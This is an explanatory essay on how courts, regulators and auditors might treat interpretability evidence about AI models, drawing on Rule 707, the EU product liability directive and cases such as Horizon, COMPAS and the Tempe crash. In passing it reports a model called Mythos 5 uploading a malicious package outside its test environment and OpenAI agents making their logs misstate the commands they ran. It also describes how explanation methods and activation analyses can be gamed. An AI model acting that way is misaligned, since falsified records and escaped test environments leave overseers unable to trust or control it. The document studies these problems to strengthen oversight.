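Some internal evidence, such as NLA descriptions and ADAG's labels, depends on another language model. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that existing evidence rules already require experts to show that any AI tool behind their testimony is reliable. He sees a gap when the witness is not an expert, because nothing in the rules squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

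The same gap could affect an incident investigation. A pharmacy manager with no training in interpretability could enter the patient's question on a public website, get a description of the model's activation at the word "tablets", and read it out in court as an account of what the model was thinking.

The proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying the tests of Rule 702 to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and took public comments until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule yet. Furman reports that it revised the draft instead and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how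 the system reliably produced the evidence.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether courts need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

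Even if the committee abandons the rule, its draft note is a useful checklist for an expert who relies on an NLA. It directs judges to ask whether the process has been validated in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether its output is reproducible, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5, which outsiders cannot reproduce, would do badly on several of these points.

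The note also says that when nobody can explain a process, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable, but that validation studies with a low error rate can overcome this problem. NLAs help to explain a model, but their descriptions come from another model that is equally hard to explain. An expert would therefore have to rely on a measured error rate, and the published rates of false claims in NLA descriptions are high.

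### The new European product liability rules

In Europe, the patient may not need an internal explanation to win. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The older rules would normally govern a chatbot already on sale by then, although a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

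A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable form. If the company refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

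It is less clear whether a company must create a new attribution graph. The directive's preamble extends disclosure to new documents that a company makes by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A patient could argue that a graph only reorganises information in the weights and the transcript. The company could reply that producing one takes new research, including many judgements about grouping and labelling. The token sequence, the model version and permission to run tests would probably be easier to obtain and more useful.

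The second way applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. If the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. Under the preamble, a claimant suing over an AI system should not have to explain the system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. The patient could therefore rely on the transcript, the 8% error rate and her medical records, without establishing whether the model represented the weekly schedule.

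A company can rebut these presumptions, and may want internal evidence to do so. The developer might present a graph tracing "daily" to a leaflet that the pharmacy chain supplied, and argue that the model was not at fault. The court should then let the patient's and the chain's experts run the same analysis, choosing their own prompts, layers and controls.

Wrong advice may also not count as a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Writing "daily" for "weekly" is a very similar error. But the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the chatbot's software composed it, and the new directive covers software. The courts will have to decide how much that difference matters.

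### Audits

An audit compares something with a criterion that the auditor has stated in advance, such as that a chatbot gives the wrong frequency for weekly drugs in fewer than one answer in 10,000. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 30,000 answers without an error, but no evidence from the model's internals. A request to explain why the model wrote "daily" is not a criterion, because no result would count as a failure. An auditor could set an internal criterion, such as that a probe detects weekly dosing for at least 95% of weekly drugs and no more than 5% of daily ones. Passing this test would show only that the model represents the dosing schedule, not that its answers are safe.

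The auditor also has to be independent of the company and able to choose the tests. If the developer selects the transcripts, runs the tools and reports only the percentages, the audit gives little more assurance than the developer's own report. METR's reviews are closer to an audit in this respect, though they are voluntary and broader than a test against one criterion.

An attribution graph is easy to repeat. With the same tokens, weights, transcoder and settings, a second analyst should get almost the same graph, including any errors the settings cause. An audit report should therefore also give results for other reasonable settings.

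The international standard *ISA 230* also requires auditors of company accounts to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what was done and why the conclusions follow. An equivalent record for an attribution graph would include the tokens, hashes of the weights and transcoder, the pruning settings, the unpruned graph, and who labelled each group of features. It should also include failed interventions and abandoned analyses, so that readers can tell whether the team published its first graph or selected the best of many.

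### Wording a finding

A finding is easier to defend if each claim in it is graded according to its evidence. The examples below are hypothetical results for the methotrexate reply.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A log or transcript with a documented origin | The reply gave the dose as "four 2.5 mg tablets daily". |
| Reproduced | Re-runs of the preserved model, with or without edits | The model wrote "daily" in 80 of 1,000 re-runs, and in 20 of 1,000 with the right leaflet. |
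| Shown by intervention | A change to the activations, with controls | Strengthening one feature produced "weekly" for nine of ten weekly drugs and none of ten daily drugs. |
| Suggested by internals | A graph, probe, lens or NLA reading without a successful intervention | A probe for weekly dosing gave a high score at "tablets". |
| Conjectured | An inference that nobody has tested | The model may have learned the error from text in which most tablets are daily. |

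Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead grade claims by how much access the investigator has. In their hypothetical financial chatbot case, they assign low confidence even to behaviour that outsiders observed, because the model has since changed. This approach seems to misrank some claims. A well-preserved transcript is strong evidence of what the model wrote, even if the model no longer exists, while a developer with full access can still misread a graph. They do warn that internal techniques give indications of a cause, not automatic proof.

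The grades describe kinds of evidence, so a higher grade does not always make a claim more useful. A court may learn more about causation from re-runs with the right leaflet than from an intervention on a feature, which shows what the feature can do but not necessarily what it did in this reply. Even a recorded claim needs care if the model could have falsified the record, as OpenAI's agents sometimes did with their commands.

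The word "believed" usually hides several grades in one claim. According to the account that Anthropic later withdrew, Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation". A version that stays within the evidence from the September assessment might read:

> In 72% of its actions, the model described what it saw as part of a simulation (recorded). When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers acknowledging that they might ranged from almost none to about 88%, depending on when they asked (reproduced). Technical signs that the system was real did not change how often the model acted outside its test environment (reproduced). Its activations showed slightly more signs of uncertainty than a control did (suggested by internals). It may have had doubts that it did not write down (conjectured).

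This is much longer than the original and would make a worse headline. But if a critic showed that the control was badly matched, the company would have to withdraw only the sentence about the activations.

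## Precedents from earlier automated decisions

Even a carefully worded finding is of limited use if nobody outside the company can check it. Courts and regulators faced this problem well before language models, in disputes over credit limits, prison sentences, teachers' jobs and DNA evidence. The outcome of some disputes depended on an explanation of how the software reached one result, but more depended on other evidence.

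### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain individual refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough.

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so the lender can compute the reasons exactly. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark, then reports the largest shortfalls as standard phrases called reason codes. Benchmarks that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts include the average among applicants who only just passed and the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 150.

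| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 52 | 22 | 55 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 45 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 105 | 152 | 47 | 180 | 75 |

Compared with people who barely passed, her main problem is using too much of her available credit, but compared with all applicants, it is her late payments. Both answers are faithful because the score is the sum of these points, but they answer different questions. An investigator makes a similar choice when deciding whether to contrast "daily" with "weekly" or with another word.

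More complex models combine factors in ways that a simple sum cannot capture. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), addressed these models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which states that a lender must give accurate reasons whatever technology it uses, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. A footnote warns that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. A second circular, 2023-03, covers the CFPB's sample forms. It says that a lender cannot simply tick the closest reason on the list, and that one that cuts somebody's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

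The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second among the documents withdrawn with it. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* says the decision is not necessarily final, and NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the CFPB did not question the documents' reasoning. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have official guidance on how this requirement applies to complex models.

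### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Other couples reported similar experiences, and New York's financial regulator investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions.

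The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) uses two kinds of evidence. Investigators ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They also had the bank explain its decision about each person who had complained to them. In every case the bank could identify lawful factors, such as debts, income or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

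The regression was the stronger evidence against discrimination, because a lawful reason for one woman's low limit does not establish that the model treats women fairly in general, and the bank had an interest in finding such reasons. But the regression could not show why any particular woman's limit was low. The bank had been able to work that out all along, but the law did not require it to tell these customers, because they had received credit, even if less than they wanted. The New York State Department of Financial Services concluded that more openness could have reduced the confusion, so explaining each decision might have prevented much of the dispute.

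### Secret scores in court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Northpointe, the program's developer, treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how often police had arrested him, but could not see how the program turned them into a score.

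Loomis lost his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016), largely because the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the COMPAS risk assessment. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, like the claim that the chatbot would not have written "daily" if it had had the right leaflet. An investigator can test the claim about the leaflet by re-running the chatbot, but nobody could test the judge's claim, which came from the person whose decision Loomis was challenging.

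An explanation of how COMPAS produced Loomis's score would have settled at least one dispute in the case. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state replied that it only compared men with other men. The explanation would not have answered his more basic objection that COMPAS scores rest on group data. The court accepted that such scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. It required reports containing the scores to warn judges about this limitation and about the secrecy of COMPAS's method, and ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long.

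The judges themselves knew little about the program. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She thought the court had made a mistake in refusing Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

In Houston, the secrecy of teacher-rating software counted against the school district that used it. The district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with software that neither the teachers nor the district could inspect. According to Education Week (2017), teachers could lose their jobs over these ratings, and their union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine of them.

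In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas distinguished two kinds of accuracy in teacher ratings. The first was whether the ratings measured good teaching. He rejected the claim that they were too poor a measure to be constitutional, because the Constitution lets governments use crude measures. The second was whether SAS, the company that produced the ratings, had calculated each one correctly by its own method. The teachers had a strong case here because the district conceded that no teacher could reproduce her score, and their expert had also failed to do so despite far better access to the code than any teacher would get.

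The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them tested independently. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the appeal court ruled that this was no substitute for the samples. A patient would be in a similar position if the pharmacy chain had deleted the chatbot's input and could offer only a description of how the model normally works.

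Explaining one teacher's score would not have been enough, because each score depended on the data for other teachers' students. The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating would cost money and might change everyone else's rating. The judge allowed the claim about fair procedure to continue without finding that any particular score was wrong, and the parties then settled. The district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs, according to the national teachers' union, AFT.

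### Access to DNA software

After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, New Jersey prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to analyse DNA samples that were too small or too mixed for ordinary methods. TrueAllele produces a likelihood ratio for whether the suspect, rather than an unrelated person, contributed to the sample. Its results linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask.

Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. Mark Perlin, the state's expert witness and a co-founder of the company that makes the software, argued that they did not need it. He estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach.

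In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered fuller access to the code under a protective order. Perlin had cited more than 30 validation studies and publications, but nobody outside the company had checked that the code correctly carried out the method. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the state relied on.

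The judges also cited programs in which outside reviewers had found faults. New York City had used its own DNA program in thousands of prosecutions before a federal judge unsealed the code. Reviewers found that the program did not work as intended, and the city abandoned it. The court wrote that reviewers had also found errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. The makers of STRmix (2021) replied that several briefs supporting Pickett had described their software incorrectly.

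Other judges have required less. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that existing independent tests of TrueAllele were sufficient without the source code, according to the National Law Review. The Third Circuit includes New Jersey, so a defendant's access to the code there may depend on whether the case is in state or federal court. Courts that look more closely may still admit the evidence. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), a New Jersey Superior Court trial judge held a hearing on STRmix and then admitted its results.

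Source code would be less informative about a language model. It could reveal a fault in the serving software, such as the one that corrupted some of Claude's answers in 2025, but the reason the model produced "daily" is mostly in its weights, which nobody can read line by line. Upturn's point about versions applies here too. A study showing that attribution graphs worked on an earlier model is weak evidence that they work on the model that advised the patient.

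### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999, the British Post Office required its branch managers to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. Horizon often showed shortfalls that they could not explain. Courts convicted more than 900 managers of theft, fraud or false accounting, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

English law made these convictions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed this rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence otherwise. A branch manager therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the records of faults belonged to Fujitsu.

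More than 500 branch managers sued the Post Office over its Horizon accounting system. Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors were decisive in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), in which Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely without the managers' knowledge. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

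A full explanation of one shortfall could have cleared a manager at the original trial. It would have listed every transaction, including any that Fujitsu had inserted. For many branches, nobody established where the money had supposedly gone, but general evidence that Horizon was unreliable was later enough to make the convictions unsafe.

The same presumption could mislead someone investigating an AI incident. Most people would not assume that a chatbot's answers are correct, but they might well assume that the log records those answers accurately. OpenAI's agents sometimes made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran, so an investigator should check an agent's log against records that the agent could not alter.

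### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. For its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her at each moment.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software expected |
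|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not moving into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary, or continuing along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |
| 0.2 | – | The car started to slow down |

This per-decision explanation showed that the software discarded Herzberg's previous positions whenever it reclassified her, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms.

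The investigators could also use re-runs. Uber played the recorded sensor data through a later version of the software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had disabled, and found that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Even so, the board named the safety operator's inattention as the probable cause, rather than the misclassification. She was looking at her phone instead of the road. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicles. Investigators learned from the trace why the car failed to brake, and from interviews and company records why nobody had prepared for such a failure. If investigators traced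 "daily" to the wrong leaflet, they would still need to find out why the pharmacy chain had put no check between the chatbot and its patients.

It also helped the investigators that Uber's engineers had defined categories such as "vehicle" and "bicycle" in advance, and that the software recorded which one it was using. With a language model, an analyst has to work out afterwards what the features stand for, and may label them wrongly.

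The most useful kind of evidence differed between these cases. The trace was essential to understanding the Tempe crash, but regression mattered more in the Apple Card inquiry, and error logs mattered more in the Horizon case. In all three, an outsider with legal power obtained the company's records. Loomis and the Houston teachers never got equivalent access, and nobody established whether their scores were right.

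### Scoring the factors in one decision

Machine-learning researchers have developed general methods for explaining individual decisions without looking inside the model. The two best known, LIME and SHAP, score each input factor by its contribution to the result.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model $f$ on each copy $x_k$, and looks for a simple weighted sum $g$ that gives similar answers:

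$$\min_g \sum_k \pi(x_k)\,\big(f(x_k) - g(x_k)\big)^2$$

Here $\pi(x_k)$ gives more importance to copies close to the original. In practice, the method also limits how many factors $g$ can use. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. For the methotrexate reply, the software could delete random words from the prompt and record the probability of "daily" each time. If deleting "tablets" usually lowered that probability, "tablets" would get a positive weight.

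SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

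$N$ is the set of all $n$ factors, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the factors in $S$ have their real values. The software usually fills in the other factors with values from other people's data, so the choice of those people affects the scores, just as the benchmark affects reason codes.

Suppose a lender's model refuses 10% of applicants on average, 20% of those with only one of a late payment or a high balance, and 80% of those with both. For an applicant with both, adding the late payment first raises the risk of refusal by 10 points, and adding it second raises it by 60. The late payment's SHAP score is the average of the two, 35 points. The high balance gets the same score, so together they account for the full 70-point increase. But if the applicant had not missed that payment, her risk would have been 60 points lower, and she could easily misread the 35-point score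 as that difference.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial inputs, which a dishonest company can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built deliberately biased models. One used data on criminal defendants, including their COMPAS records, and classified real defendants entirely by race. A second component learned to recognise the altered copies that the explanation software produces, and for those the model used an irrelevant feature the researchers had invented instead of race.

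LIME then ranked the invented feature as the most important. SHAP was harder to fool, but its explanations also often hid the role of race. A regression on the model's real decisions, like the one in the Apple Card inquiry, would have exposed the bias, because the model's decisions were unbiased only for inputs that did not describe a real person.

A company can also mislead people with explanation methods that were not built to deceive. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most, and sometimes about whether a factor had counted for or against the result. Practitioners facing such conflicts had no principled way to resolve them and tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

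*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines the legal consequences of letting a company explain a decision in which it has a stake. Developers debugging their own model want the correct explanation, but a lender explaining a refusal would prefer one that doesn't lead to a lawsuit. The lender also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. If several explanations are defensible, it can pick the most convenient one without lying, and the applicant has no correct answer to check it against. The paper argues that an outside examiner who can query the model would do better to test it directly than to rely on the company's explanations.

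This objection applies to several of the earlier cases. Goldman Sachs explained its own credit decisions, Perlin vouched for his own company's software, and the Post Office vouched for Horizon. The bank's explanations were easier to trust because the regulator had the underlying data and could analyse it independently.

### What carries over to internal traces

Internal traces have almost the same disagreement problem. Mahale found that two defensible combinations of settings usually led to different statements about the same behaviour of GPT-2 small. Interventions on the real model can rule out a graph that makes wrong predictions, but they may still leave several candidates, as they did in the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues examined.

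Interventions help more with the problem of approximation. LIME's weighted sum is a separate and much simpler model than the one being explained. An attribution graph also comes from a substitute model, but the investigator can test any important step by intervening on the original. LIME and SHAP don't allow this because they describe only how the output depends on the input, without identifying any intermediate steps to test.

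The weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited remains in a milder form. Strongly amplifying a feature can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Setting the feature to a value it took in a real run is safer, but its combination with the other activations may still be unusual. Training a chatbot to produce innocent-looking activations would probably take a lot of work, and a dishonest developer could more easily run the analysis on a different version of the model.

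The developer of a closed model can still use interventions to favor its own interests, because it chooses which ones to run and report. Outsiders are worse off here than with LIME, which they can run themselves if they can query the model. The best protection is to let the other side choose some of the interventions after it has seen the graph. The patient's expert could then ask the developer to suppress the feature that its account depends on most, and a developer who expected this would have less to gain from publishing a selective graph.
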